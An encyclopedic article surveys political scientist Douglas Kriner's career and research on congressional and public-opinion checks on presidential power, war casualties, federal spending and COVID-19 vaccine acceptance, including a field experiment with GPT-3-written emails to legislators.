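# Douglas Kriner: a political scientist's work on Congress, the presidency, public opinion and AI

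## Education, academic posts and books

Douglas L. Kriner is a political scientist at Cornell University who studies what restrains American presidents. Most of his work concerns the separation of powers, the division of authority among Congress, the president and the courts that lets each check the others. He has written or co-written five books. Three ask whether Congress or the public can restrain a president even when Congress passes no law. The other two examine who bears the burden of presidents' wars and who benefits from presidents' spending. With Sarah Kreps, a colleague at Cornell, he has also studied public opinion on vaccines and run an early experiment on whether legislators answer AI-written emails.

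### Career

Kriner earned an undergraduate degree from MIT in 2001 and a doctorate in government from Harvard in 2006, according to *Douglas Kriner*, a Boston University profile from his years on the faculty. At Boston University he was an associate professor of political science and director of undergraduate studies. Around the time of the 2016 presidential election he was directing the department's graduate studies, according to a Groton School report on a talk he gave about the campaign. He taught the presidency, Congress, quantitative methods and the domestic politics of using military force, as well as a course called America in the Age of Terrorism.

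He was still in Boston in July 2017, when the university announced two prizes for his fourth book, and at some point after that he moved to Cornell. By March 2023 he was the Clinton Rossiter Professor in American Institutions in Cornell's Department of Government and also a professor in the Brooks School, the university's school of public policy, as Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reported for Cornell. (Rossiter taught at Cornell and wrote about the presidency himself.)

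Kriner is listed as faculty director of Cornell's Institute of Politics and Global Affairs, a third post at the university, in the author note to *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a commentary he and Kreps published with Brookings the same month. Newsday reported that Cornell started the institute in the 2019–20 academic year under Steve Israel, a former Democratic congressman from Long Island. Kriner's short biography at his publisher, University of Chicago Press' *Douglas L. Kriner*, gives only the Rossiter chair and the Department of Government, so it is unclear whether he still holds the other two posts in 2026.

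The Boston profile lists his interests as American political institutions, the separation of powers and military policymaking. A later biography, ScholarLink's *Dr. Douglas Kriner*, adds foreign policy and health policy.

### The argument over presidential power

The framers of the Constitution divided power so that no branch could govern alone. Congress writes the laws and controls the money. The president can veto bills and commands the armed forces, and the courts can strike down what either does. James Madison argued in Federalist No. 51 (1788) that officials in each branch would have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

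For a long time, many political scientists thought presidents were rather weak. Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) taught a generation of them that a president mostly gets his way by persuading people who don't have to obey him. Vietnam and Watergate changed this view. In 1973 the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. published *The Imperial Presidency*, and his title became the usual name for the thesis that modern presidents have escaped effective control by Congress and the courts.

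Much of the case for that thesis rests on unilateral action, meaning a policy change a president makes without a new law, for example by executive order. Such an order takes effect even if most members of Congress dislike it. To undo it, they have to pass a bill, which a minority of senators can usually block by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators can keep the order in force, and a president's own party nearly always has that many. Courts can also overturn an order, but only if somebody sues, and judges have often declined to decide disputes about war.

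Congressional control was hardest to argue for in matters of war. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress for a vote, and later presidents claimed similar authority. Kriner's book on Congress and war argued against what Boston University's *Prof Kriner Wins D. B. Hardeman Prize* calls "the conventional wisdom of congressional irrelevance in military affairs". William Howell and Jon Pevehouse had already argued in *While Dangers Gather* (2007) that Congress constrains presidents' decisions to use force. The American Political Science Association's *Presidents and Executive Politics Award Recipients* lists Howell and Pevehouse among the 2008 winners of the Richard E. Neustadt Award for the best book on executive politics.

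The phrase "imperial presidency" is still in use, and people still worry about what it describes. In September 2026, Dalmia (2026) published the transcript of a panel called "Checking the Imperial Presidency" in *Protecting the Republic When an Angel Isn't in the Oval Office*. A month later, Weiser (2026) called on Congress to place stronger checks on the presidency in *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Her position and Kriner's can both be right, at least in part, because hearings and bad polls may already do presidents some political harm even if Congress should have stronger tools.

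### The five books

AbeBooks' *Douglas L. Kriner*, a bookseller's biography, covers the first four books, and ScholarLink supplies the co-author and year of the fifth.

- *The Casualty Gap: The Causes and Consequences of American Military Policymaking* (Oxford, 2010), with Francis Shen. Since the Korean War, poorer American communities have suffered more of the country's war deaths than richer ones, and this inequality has had effects on politics and policy.
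- *After the Rubicon: Congress, Presidents, and the Politics of Waging War* (Chicago, 2010). Congress influences whether presidents start military actions, how they conduct them and how long they continue, even when it fails to write its preferences into law. Winner of the D.B. Hardeman Prize.
- *The Particularistic President: Executive Branch Politics and Political Inequality* (Cambridge, 2015), with Andrew Reeves. Electoral and party incentives lead presidents to steer federal resources to politically useful places, a habit Kriner and Reeves call presidential particularism. Winner of the 2016 Neustadt Award.
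- *Investigating the President: Congressional Checks on Presidential Power* (Princeton, 2016), with Eric Schickler of the University of California, Berkeley. Investigations by congressional committees put political pressure on presidents and can change policy. Winner of the 2017 Neustadt Award and the 2017 Richard F. Fenno Jr. Prize.
- *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency: How Public Opinion Checks the Unilateral Executive* (Chicago, 2020), with Dino Christenson. Presidents who could act alone often hold back because they expect the public to punish them for it.

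University of Chicago Press lists the last of these as his most recent book.

*After the Rubicon*, *Investigating the President* and *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* share an argument that is Kriner's main contribution to the debate. The imperial presidency thesis mostly concerns formal checks such as laws, veto overrides and court rulings. Kriner grants that Congress often can't manage these. But a committee chair can open an investigation without 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can't veto a hearing. If news of the hearing lowers the president's approval rating, continuing the policy does the president more political harm. The president may then change course, and a president who expects this reaction may not start the policy at all.

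Public opinion can restrain a president only if the public reacts and the president cares. Neither is guaranteed, especially when voters judge almost everything by party. The argument is also hard to test, because counts of orders and vetoes miss the plans a president drops in expectation of trouble.

In *The Particularistic President*, Kriner and Reeves doubt that presidents act for the whole country when they have federal money to direct. This challenges an old defense of strong presidents, which is that they answer to the whole country while each member of Congress answers to one state or district. *The Casualty Gap* is the furthest from the argument about the branches, but it bears on the idea that public anger restrains a president at war, because that anger may be spread unevenly if casualties are.

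In April 2014, the LBJ Foundation named *After the Rubicon* the 25th winner of the Hardeman Prize, a $10,000 award it funds for books on Congress (LBJ Foundation, 2014). It held the ceremony at the Library of Congress on April 30. AbeBooks dates the award to 2013. The selection committee included Tom Daschle, a former senator, and Thomas Mann, a scholar at the Brookings Institution. Earlier winners include Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson.

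Kriner is the only author on APSA's list for 1999 to 2025 who won the Neustadt Award in consecutive years. Andrew Rudalevige also won twice, but nineteen years apart. *Investigating the President* also won the Fenno Prize, which is for legislative studies. Boston University's *Prof Kriner Wins Back-to-Back Neustadt Awards & the Fenno Prize* (2017) explains that the book impressed scholars of Congress as well as scholars of the presidency.

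### Three kinds of evidence

Kriner has used three quite different methods, and how far to believe a given finding depends a good deal on which one produced it.

The first four books rest mainly on observational studies, in which researchers study events they don't control. For *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler analyzed nearly thirteen thousand days of congressional hearings from 1898 through 2014. Such evidence covers real presidents facing real stakes over more than a century, but it makes cause and effect hard to establish. If a president's approval falls in months with many hearings, the hearings may have pushed it down. But committee chairs may instead have gone after a president who was already unpopular, or a scandal may have caused both the hearings and the bad polls. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the hearings, and they can adjust statistically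 only for the alternatives they think of and can measure.

Researchers can avoid this problem with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different information or wording and compare their answers. They might tell half the sample that a president made a policy by executive order and the other half that Congress passed it as a law. Because the versions are assigned randomly, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in approval larger than chance would explain must come from the wording. But the experiment measures only how people answer a questionnaire, usually minutes after reading a sentence or two. It doesn't show whether they would notice a real executive order or remember it when they vote.

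Field experiments use random assignment in people's ordinary lives. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, as they describe in their commentary for Brookings. Students had written some of the letters, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year, had written the rest. They compared how often the offices replied to each kind. Because the legislators were handling their mail as usual, the Kreps and Kriner experiment measured real behavior in a more controlled way than a survey or an archive of hearings quite allows. But replies are a limited measure, since an office can answer a letter politely and ignore what it asks for. Researchers also can't randomly assign a war or a congressional investigation to a president, so they have to rely mostly on the historical record for the largest questions in Kriner's books.

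## Evidence from historical records: war, investigations and federal spending

Before 2010, political scientists studying Congress and war mostly asked who decides to start a war. In *After the Rubicon*, Kriner (2010) also studied wars after the troops had arrived.

### How Congress can shape a war

Kriner argues that Congress can influence a war without passing legislation. Criticism from Congress lowers the president's popularity at home, as investigations generally do. It can also encourage the enemy. A foreign government that sees American legislators trying to cut off money for a war may conclude that the Americans will soon leave, and hold out instead of making concessions. The president then has to fight harder for the same result. A president who expects both effects has reason to fight a smaller and shorter war, or to stay out.

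The foreign half of the argument is a little awkward, because an enemy who holds out can also prolong a war. Kriner claims that presidents anticipate this and want to leave sooner.

Kriner tested the argument mainly with the party balance in Congress. If it was right, presidents whose party held more seats would expect less trouble from Congress and so use force more readily, on a larger scale and for longer. He found this pattern in American uses of force after 1945. Linda Fowler, a political scientist at Dartmouth, wrote in her endorsement of the book that party balance explained the duration of conflicts better than the strategic factors that scholars of war usually study.

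Kriner (2015), in *Accountability Without Deliberation?*, reported on how Congress acted after the start of twenty major uses of force between 1945 and 2004, all involving ground troops or sustained firepower. The strength of the opposition party was the best predictor of when and how intensely Congress challenged the president with bills and investigations. When the president's party fell from 57% of the seats to 47%, the expected number of challenges rose tenfold.

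The Iraq War shows how party control of Congress affects investigations. While Republicans controlled the House, its Armed Services Committee spent five hours on hearings about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In the 1990s, the House had heard over 140 hours of testimony on whether Bill Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list. Democrats won Congress in 2006, and in their first year in control they held more critical oversight hearings on the war than Republicans had in the previous four years. The increase coincided with the change in control of the committees in January 2007, not with a sudden change in the war.

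The tenfold figure describes Congress's behavior and doesn't show that any president changed a war because of the extra hearings. For that, Kriner relied on separate analyses of how wars unfolded, which have a selection problem. If presidents who face a hostile Congress start only the wars they expect to win quickly, wars under divided government will be shorter on average even if Congress does nothing once the fighting starts. Congress would still have influenced the president, but through the president's fear of it beforehand rather than through anything it did during the war. Twenty wars is also a small sample for telling these explanations apart.

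### The Marines in Beirut, 1982–84

A single well-documented war can be useful to study because the records may show what officials worried about. Kriner devoted a chapter of *After the Rubicon* to the Marines Ronald Reagan sent to Lebanon, using documents from the Reagan Library.

The Marines first landed in Beirut in August 1982 to oversee the evacuation of Palestinian fighters. They left within weeks, then returned as part of a multinational force after the assassination of Lebanon's president-elect and a massacre of Palestinian refugees. Reagan now wanted them to help the Lebanese government regain control and to encourage Syria and Israel to withdraw. By the fall of 1983 they were supporting one side in a civil war and taking casualties. Congress passed a resolution that let them stay for 18 months. In his signing statement, Reagan denied that he would need congressional authorization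 once a legal time limit ran out. On October 23 a suicide bomber destroyed the Marines' barracks and killed 241 Americans. On February 7, 1984, Reagan agreed to pull the Marines out, and the last of them left on February 26.

Kriner saw congressional pressure as an important part of this. He argued that opponents in Congress did more than repeat what the White House already knew from polls and the news from Beirut. In *War Powers Reform*, Waxman (2024) cites this evidence to argue that legal scholars underrate the political checks on presidents. He also cites Kriner's finding that Reagan's officials concluded that opposition over Lebanon would narrow their military options in other crises.

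Evans and Potter (2019), in *When Do Leaders Change Course?*, give a different explanation for why the Marines left. They studied declassified records of the administration's debates and considered what would probably have happened if events had gone differently at three turning points. They found that the bombing made Reagan more determined to stay. Among his advisers, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger still wanted to leave and Secretary of State George Shultz still wanted to stay. Public support rose for a while after Reagan defended the mission on television. By the end of January only 33% approved of his handling of Lebanon, and his chief of staff wanted to disengage, but Reagan still refused. Then the Lebanese army, on which his whole plan depended, fell apart in the first week of February, and within days he agreed to withdraw the Marines.

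Evans and Potter have the better case on timing. Reagan put up with weeks of bad polls and angry legislators and withdrew the Marines only when the plan had plainly failed. But the events they describe suggest a larger role for Congress than they conclude. On January 26 Reagan asked for a timetable for a phased drawdown, partly to calm Congress, and six days later he approved in principle replacing the Marines with a smaller force. When the Lebanese army collapsed, his only alternative to leaving was a much bigger ground war, and he could expect a hard fight with Congress over it. Congress may therefore have helped rule out escalation even if it didn't cause the withdrawal. Memories of Vietnam had also made Reagan reluctant to escalate, so it is hard to say how much difference Congress made.

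Evans and Potter do credit Kriner with noticing that the administration meant to expand the Beirut mission after the bombing, which most writers on the subject had missed. They also caution that one small intervention can't disprove the influence of domestic politics on other wars.

### Fear of being blamed alone

Hulme (2025), in *War and Responsibility*, agrees with Kriner that presidents are less free than they look, but thinks the constraint comes earlier. He writes that presidents can find a legal argument for almost any use of force, but that the prospect of taking all the blame if it goes badly holds them back. He calls this "loss responsibility costs".

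Hulme works this out with game theory. In the model, a president who goes to war without a vote in Congress expects a payoff of

p − sf − (1 − p)kf/β

Here f is the amount of force used, p is the chance of winning and s is the cost of fighting per unit of force. The last term is the blame for a defeat, which counts only if the war is lost, with probability 1 − p. The blame grows with the size of the war and shrinks as support in Congress, β, rises (k sets the scale). More force improves the odds of winning but increases the blame for a defeat, so a president with little support in Congress does best with a smaller war or none. A formal vote to authorize the war removes the last term, because legislators who voted for it share the blame.

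Kriner argued that several presidents who said they didn't need a vote to authorize military action asked Congress for one anyway because it gave them political cover. Legislators would rather not vote, because they know that supporting a war can make it harder to criticize later. John Kerry and Hillary Clinton both voted for the Iraq war in 2002 and struggled to attack it when they ran for president. When the Islamic State advanced across Iraq in 2014, many members of Congress demanded action from Barack Obama but avoided a vote authorizing it.

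Hulme predicts from the model that presidents will fight full-scale wars only with formal authorization. They will fight smaller wars without it, but nearly always with informal support from Congress. He checked this against American foreign policy crises from 1945 to 2022, using legislators' speeches to measure support for force before it began. Korea is the one full-scale war that a president started without a vote, and Hulme thinks Truman's successors learned from his political troubles not to repeat it. Smaller wars such as Panama in 1989 mostly had support in Congress even though it had not voted to authorize them.

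*After the Rubicon* leaves readers wondering why presidents so often act without Congress if it matters so much. Hulme's article answers that Congress often prefers them to. But support in Congress may also follow the president's lead. Members of his party are likely to speak up for a war once they know he wants one, and their speeches would then correlate with the use of force without having limited it. The rule about formal votes also depends on very few cases, because the United States has fought only a handful of full-scale wars since Korea.

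### The Iran war as a later test

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, immediately said that Donald Trump bore full responsibility for any bad consequences, which is the kind of threat Hulme has in mind. Hulme thought the strike could still fit his theory. Israel had already weakened Iran's defenses, so the White House may have considered the risk low, and Republicans who had long wanted a hard line on Iran controlled both chambers. The Senate then voted 53 to 47 against requiring congressional approval for further action against Iran (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*).

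The Iran war that began on February 28, 2026 is a harder case. Iran retaliated against military and civilian targets across the region, including in countries that had not joined the attack on it. By July 17, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, were accusing Trump of defying Congress and asking lawmakers to act more firmly.

A long war fought in open defiance of Congress would be evidence against Hulme's view that presidents go against it only with isolated strikes and other low-risk operations. It would be less surprising on Kriner's account, since a president whose party controls both chambers should face fewer challenges. But it would show that a president can keep fighting despite the political damage. It is much harder to know whether Trump would have fought a larger war with no opposition at all. Kriner's statistics on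 war end in 2004, so applying them to Iran is an extrapolation.

### Whose communities lose soldiers

Kriner's and Hulme's arguments both depend on voters noticing a war's losses, and some voters live much closer to those losses than others. For *The Casualty Gap*, Kriner and Shen used National Archives records of the hometowns of more than 400,000 Americans who died in World War II, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. They matched the hometowns to census figures on income and education, then compared casualty rates in richer and poorer communities.

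They found no gap in World War II. The one that opened in Korea showed up in education as well as income.

Part of the explanation is who entered the military. In World War II the draft took men from nearly every part of society, and the armed forces turned away many of the poorest men because they were ill or couldn't read. During the Korean War the government began granting draft deferments to college students, most of whom came from better-off families, and it continued to do so for most of the Vietnam War. After the draft ended in 1973, military pay and benefits appealed most to people with few good jobs nearby. The services also tend to put recruits with more schooling and higher test scores into technical jobs, which are usually safer than the infantry. So even among people who enlist, those from poorer places may be more likely to see combat.

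The records are stronger evidence of the gap between communities than of its causes. Many of the dead soldiers were probably poor themselves, but hometown data can't prove it, because a soldier from a poor county may have come from one of its richer families.

The same difficulty is more serious in Kriner and Shen's later paper on the 2016 election, *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot-Box Defeat*. They compared Trump's share of the vote with Mitt Romney's in 2012 and found that Trump gained more in places that had lost more people in Iraq and Afghanistan, even after they adjusted for income, education and other characteristics. By their estimate, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin could all have gone to Hillary Clinton if their casualty rates had been modestly lower.

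Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and by fewer than 80,000 votes altogether, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have changed the result. The data also don't show who those voters were. Bereaved families and their friends may have turned against the party in power, or people in the same counties with no connection to the military may have switched for other reasons. Places that send many recruits to war often have weak local economies, and adjusting for income and education may miss some of what drew voters there to Trump. I think the paper is good evidence that casualties and Trump's gains went together, but weaker evidence that the wars cost Clinton the election.

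### Investigations and presidential approval

In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler moved from war to alleged misconduct of every kind in the executive branch. They searched the published records of congressional hearings for investigations of such misconduct and counted the days each one took. Counting days gives more weight to an inquiry like Watergate, which ran for months, than to a hearing that lasted one afternoon.

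Party control mattered for investigations too. House committees investigated the president far more when the opposition party held the chamber. The connection was weaker in the Senate.

They compared the number of hearing days in each month since 1953 with the president's approval in the polls. Twenty additional days of hearings in a month were associated with a drop in approval of about 2.5 percentage points. A popular president could ignore such a modest drop, especially given how many hearings it took. It would matter more to a president near 50% approval with an election coming, especially if the hearings continued for several months.

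To estimate the effect, Kriner and Schickler adjusted for other influences on approval, such as the economy. Scandals are harder to adjust for, partly because hearings often bring out the damaging facts, as when a White House aide told the Senate Watergate committee in 1973 that Richard Nixon had a taping system. In such cases, it isn't obvious how to divide the damage between the hearing and the misconduct.

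### Where federal money goes

Presidents also use federal spending to win support. Kriner and Reeves studied federal grants to every county from 1984 to 2008 for *The Particularistic President* and a related article. They wanted to know whether presidents send more money to swing states, which either party might win, and to core states, which reliably vote for the president's party.

Rich and poor counties differ in too many ways to compare directly, so Kriner and Reeves followed the same counties as their political position changed. For instance, when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton in 2001, strongly Republican states replaced strongly Democratic ones as core states, although the counties in them had changed little.

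Counties received more federal money when they were in a swing state or a core state. Members of Congress from the president's party also secured more for their districts, but the difference was much smaller. The advantage of swing states grew in years when a president was running for re-election, and the largest gains went to swing-state counties that already voted heavily for the president's party. These counties have many supporters who might otherwise stay home, and a few thousand votes could matter in a swing state.

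Differences in the parties' policy goals could also explain the results for core states. A Republican administration that spends more on farm programs, for example, will send more money to rural Republican counties even if nobody in the White House considers the electoral effect. Congress also fixes many grants by formula, and local officials in some places are better at applying for the rest. The best evidence in the book that presidents steer money for votes is the extra money that swing states get in re-election years. That timing is much harder to explain by policy goals, because a party's goals don't usually change every four years and then change back.

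## Evidence from surveys: presidential power, war and vaccines

Congress can rarely overturn an executive order, so a president whose bills are stuck has good reason to sign a lot of orders. In *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*, Christenson and Kriner asked why presidents don't sign more.

### Why presidents might hold back

They argue that when a president acts alone and opponents in Congress or the courts criticize the action, public support for it falls. That hurts the president politically, for example by making it harder to win support for the rest of the agenda. A president who expects this may decide not to act. Congress and the courts "constrain the president via the public, not really on their own", as Christenson put it in the Niskanen Center podcast *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023).

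Christenson and Kriner ran experiments in nationally representative surveys to test whether criticism lowers support. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*, published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2017, summarizes them. One experiment was about the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's policy to limit carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone read that Obama had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the gas, and a baseline group read nothing else. A second group also read that many Democrats in Congress objected that the order could raise energy prices and eliminate jobs, and that such a big change needed a new law. The third group read the same objections from Republicans.

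Support started high and fell significantly in both groups that read criticism. Criticism from Republicans lowered support as much as criticism from Democrats, which is a little surprising, since people might have discounted complaints from the other party. Support also fell when people read congressional criticism of Obama's airstrikes against the Islamic State and of his cap on student loan payments. In two more experiments, reported in *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism*, Christenson and Kriner found that even speculation about a court challenge could lower support for a president.

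Random assignment shows that the criticism caused the drop, but the experiment doesn't show how much support a real president loses to criticism, because the baseline group heard none. In practice, the opposing party attacks nearly every major order, as Christenson complained on the podcast, so much of the loss may already be reflected in any president's ordinary poll numbers.

The argument also requires presidents to respond to the polls. Christenson and Kriner (2019), in *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, tested this with a statistical method that checks whether one series of numbers helps predict another. In simplified form, they estimated

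Oₜ = a + bOₜ₋₁ + cAₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here O is the number of major executive orders in a period, A is the president's approval rating, t − 1 marks the previous period and e is everything else. If c is zero, past approval adds nothing to a prediction based on past orders. The study found that presidents issued more major orders after their approval rose and fewer when it was low. A matching equation predicts approval from past orders, and the study found no systematic effect in that direction, according to Political Science Now's *Presidents and Popularity*.

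This is evidence against the common idea that presidents turn to executive orders when they are too weak to get anything else. But one series can help predict another without causing it. New presidents are usually popular and arrive with orders ready to sign, so approval and orders could rise together even if presidents ignored the polls.

### The orders nobody signed

Christenson and Kriner think executive orders don't hurt approval because presidents avoid the ones that would. But approval would also stay flat if the public paid no attention to executive orders. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a list of the orders presidents wanted to sign but dropped for fear of the public, and nobody has one. Jon Rogowski, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, said on the Niskanen Center podcast that such a list would be the "gold standard".

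Presidents occasionally hold back in public. In 2013 Obama considered a missile strike on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. He said he didn't need Congress's approval but asked for it, and he never launched the strike. Reeves and Rogowski (2018) report in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* that polls at the time showed the public opposed intervening and nearly 80% wanted Congress to approve any attack. Public opinion seems to have restrained Obama, but he had another reason to hold off because Russia offered a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons while Congress was debating.

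Presidents may also be less restrained about acting alone than Kriner's work suggests. Christenson and Kriner counted the actions that the New York Times treated as significant and found about one a month. Rogowski and Aaron Kaufman collected some 34,000 presidential directives of every kind from 1946 to 2020, or about 450 a year, and estimated that a fifth of them, about 90 a year, were significant.

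Rogowski and Kaufman also found that presidents use more memoranda when the other party controls Congress. Memoranda work much like executive orders but attract less attention. A president who avoids attention is presumably worried about somebody's reaction, as Christenson and Kriner would expect. But the public cannot object to a memorandum that goes unnoticed.

### What the public objects to

If people punish a president for an executive order, they may dislike the policy or the president, or they may object to anyone making policy without Congress. Researchers disagree about how much this last reason matters.

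Christenson and Kriner (2016), in *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, found little sign that Americans support a policy less when the president bypasses Congress. In one experiment, half the people read that Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through Congress, and the other half read that he was doing it alone. Support for the policy was 73% when he went through Congress and 71% when he acted alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Republicans liked the policy much less than Democrats did, but neither group cared how he went about it. An experiment on immigration gave the same result.

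They also reminded people that Obama had bypassed Congress, then asked whether they supported presidents doing so in general. Democrats strongly supported it and almost all Republicans opposed it. Reading that Congress was gridlocked changed only independents' answers, making them more favorable.

Andrew Reeves, who wrote *The Particularistic President* with Kriner, disagrees with him here. Reeves and Rogowski asked about 1,700 adults to judge three invented presidential candidates, none with a party label. One wanted to let doctors at veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, another wanted tax breaks for corporations, and the third wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some people read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, others read that they would "act without Congress", and a control group read only about the policies.

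Acting alone rather than passing a bill lowered support for Jones by 12 percentage points and for Davis by 9. Support for Smith fell by 3 points, which could be chance. Approval of how Jones, Davis and Smith would handle the issue fell by 19, 12 and 6 points, respectively. The losses were generally largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. A president most needs to keep these people's support, so their objections should matter most.

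Reeves and Rogowski also argue that Christenson and Kriner found little anger because they asked about real presidents, who take the unilateral actions they expect the public to tolerate. Asking about invented candidates avoids this problem. Christenson and Kriner don't deny that people have constitutional concerns, but they argue that party and policy all but overwhelm those concerns once people judge a concrete action in actual politics.

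The invented candidates had no party or record, so people had little to judge except the policy and the method. This makes the effects of those two factors easier to isolate, but it is also less realistic, because voters know much more about a sitting president.

Goehring and Lowande (2024), in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, used real presidents and a wider range of policies. In September 2020 they showed 4,350 adults a story about either Trump or Obama and one of 15 issues. In the story, the president took a position, worked with Congress on a bill or signed an executive order. Signing an order didn't lower approval of the president or of how he handled the issue. People thought a president who signed one had less respect for the rule of law, but this barely affected their overall judgment. Those who read about an order were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for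 Trump, but this was also true of people who had read about Obama, so the result may be due to chance.

About a week later, Goehring and Lowande contacted roughly half of these people again and told them whether the policy had worked. Approval of the president's handling of the issue was about 6 points lower among people who learned that the policy had failed. Outside an experiment, few voters would find out, because newspapers tend to report an order on the day the president signs it and seldom report on its results.

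Some evidence from Rogowski's own work supports the same conclusion. In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) found that during the pandemic people judged policies much the same whether the president or Congress had made them. In six experiments in *By All Means*, people were willing to see a stronger president when they agreed with him in a conflict with Congress.

Christenson and Kriner have the stronger case in this dispute, at least for presidents whom voters already know. But if they are right, the public does less to protect the separation of powers. If people care mainly about party and policy, a president with a popular policy can take power from Congress with little public backlash. The general dislike of unilateral power that Reeves and Rogowski describe in *No Blank Check* (2022) would restrain popular presidents too.

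### Trump's second term

Since January 2025, Trump has repeatedly taken unpopular executive actions, which *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* says most presidents avoid. For *Not with a Bang but a Whimper*, Kriner (2026) collected polls on recent presidents' executive actions. The median Biden action had 65% support, while the median action of Trump's second term had less than 40%. Only three of the second-term actions had more supporters than opponents: banning transgender women from women's sports, recognizing only two genders in government records and expanding oil and gas production.

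Some of the unpopular actions involved very large sums. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee counted over $400 billion in federal funds that the administration had blocked by early June 2025. Almost 60% of Americans opposed such freezes. Trump's tariffs, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated could raise $3.3 trillion over a decade, were about as unpopular.

Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think Trump is trying to exercise more power than previous presidents* reports a September 2025 survey of 3,445 adults. In it, 69% said Trump was trying to exercise more power than his predecessors, and 49% said both that he was doing this and that it was bad for the country. Brookings' *What Americans think about President Trump's use of executive power* cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which 54% said he was exceeding his powers and 42% disagreed.

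One result from a March 2025 survey offers some support to Reeves and Rogowski. The Fulcrum reported that two thirds of respondents opposed giving presidents direct control of agencies that Congress had made independent. Among Republicans, whose own president was claiming that control, 52% were opposed. Opposition was much higher among Democrats, at 81%.

Trump carried on despite the public's disapproval, which Congress did little to encourage. Kriner found that Congress had made almost no formal response by the end of 2025, either in hearings or on the floor. He thinks Republican members were afraid of Trump, who had carried all but three of the House districts that Republicans held and could back a challenger in a member's next primary. Kriner writes that Trump follows a "different political calculus" from most presidents and will act boldly as long as his core supporters don't mind.

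Christenson and Kriner warned in the book that a president who answered only to his base could threaten checks and balances, so they allowed for an exception like Trump's second term. The exception still weakens their argument, because the presidents most willing to abuse their power may also be the ones who care least what the majority thinks.

Trump's first term is harder to interpret. Christenson said in 2023 that low approval among independents and Democrats had limited Trump's orders about as much as similar disapproval had limited earlier presidents'. Kriner stresses in his article that most of Trump's first-term actions appealed only to his base. Both could be true if the polls affected how many orders Trump signed but not their content.

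Much of the resistance to Trump in his second term has come from judges. *Introduction to Understanding the Early Trump 47 Presidency* (Edwards 2026) describes rulings against the administration on frozen grants, fired federal workers and birthright citizenship. Christenson and Kriner expected little from formal checks like these. They may yet be right about the Supreme Court, since Jasmine Farrier argues in the same journal issue that it won't stop Trump.

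### War deaths and support for war

Kriner has also used surveys to study when the public will support a war. In 2014 he reported that people supported a proposed military action more when Congress had authorized it, which fits his view that presidents ask for a vote to get political cover. Reeves and Rogowski point out that he didn't test how people react when a president acts without a vote.

Kriner and Francis Shen ran experiments on whether the casualty gap matters to people once they know about it. Some Americans, chosen at random, read that poorer communities had suffered more of the country's war deaths. Kriner and Shen then asked all participants how many American casualties they would accept in a hypothetical future mission. Those who had read about the gap accepted fewer.

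A president could therefore lose support for a war if the gap became widely known. But Kriner and Shen told respondents about it just before asking their questions, whereas voters would have to hear about it from reporters or politicians. Voters would also hear the president's case for the war, which can raise support even after heavy losses, as Reagan's did after the Beirut bombing.

### Choosing a COVID-19 vaccine

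In July 2020, five months before the first COVID-19 vaccine was available in the United States, Kriner and Kreps joined a group of medical and public health researchers to study what would make Americans accept one. *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) used a conjoint experiment, whereas earlier polls had asked whether people would take "a vaccine" without saying how well it worked or who recommended it.

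Each of 1,971 adults saw five pairs of imaginary vaccines and chose one from each pair or neither. They also said how likely they would be to take each vaccine. The researchers varied seven features at random, which allowed 576 different vaccines. To find the effect of 90% efficacy, for example, they compared how often people chose vaccines with 90% and with 50% efficacy, averaging over all the other features:

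effect = average P(choose | 90%) − average P(choose | 50%)

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last column counts anyone who was at least slightly likely to take the vaccine.

| Change in the vaccine | Choosing it | Willing to take it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Efficacy 70% instead of 50% | +7 | +5 |
| Efficacy 90% instead of 50% | +16 | +9 |
| Protection for 5 years instead of 1 | +5 | +2 |
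| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | +4 |
| Mild side effects in 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 10 | +1* | +2 |
| Emergency authorization instead of full approval | −3 | −2 |
| Made in the UK instead of the US | −4 | −2 |
| Made in China instead of the US | −13 | −10 |
| Endorsed by Joe Biden instead of Trump | +2* | +2* |
| Endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of Trump | +9 | +7 |
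| Endorsed by the World Health Organization instead of Trump | +6 | +5 |

*Could be chance.

Efficacy had the largest effect on people's willingness to take a vaccine, but politics also mattered a lot. Making the vaccine in China instead of the United States put off more people than a hundredfold increase in the risk of hospitalization or death. Emergency authorization had a smaller effect, which was good news for public health officials because the first vaccines were released under one.

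Every vaccine had an endorser, so nobody judged one without an endorsement. The CDC's 9-point advantage over Trump could therefore mean that the CDC's endorsement attracted people, that Trump's put them off, or both.

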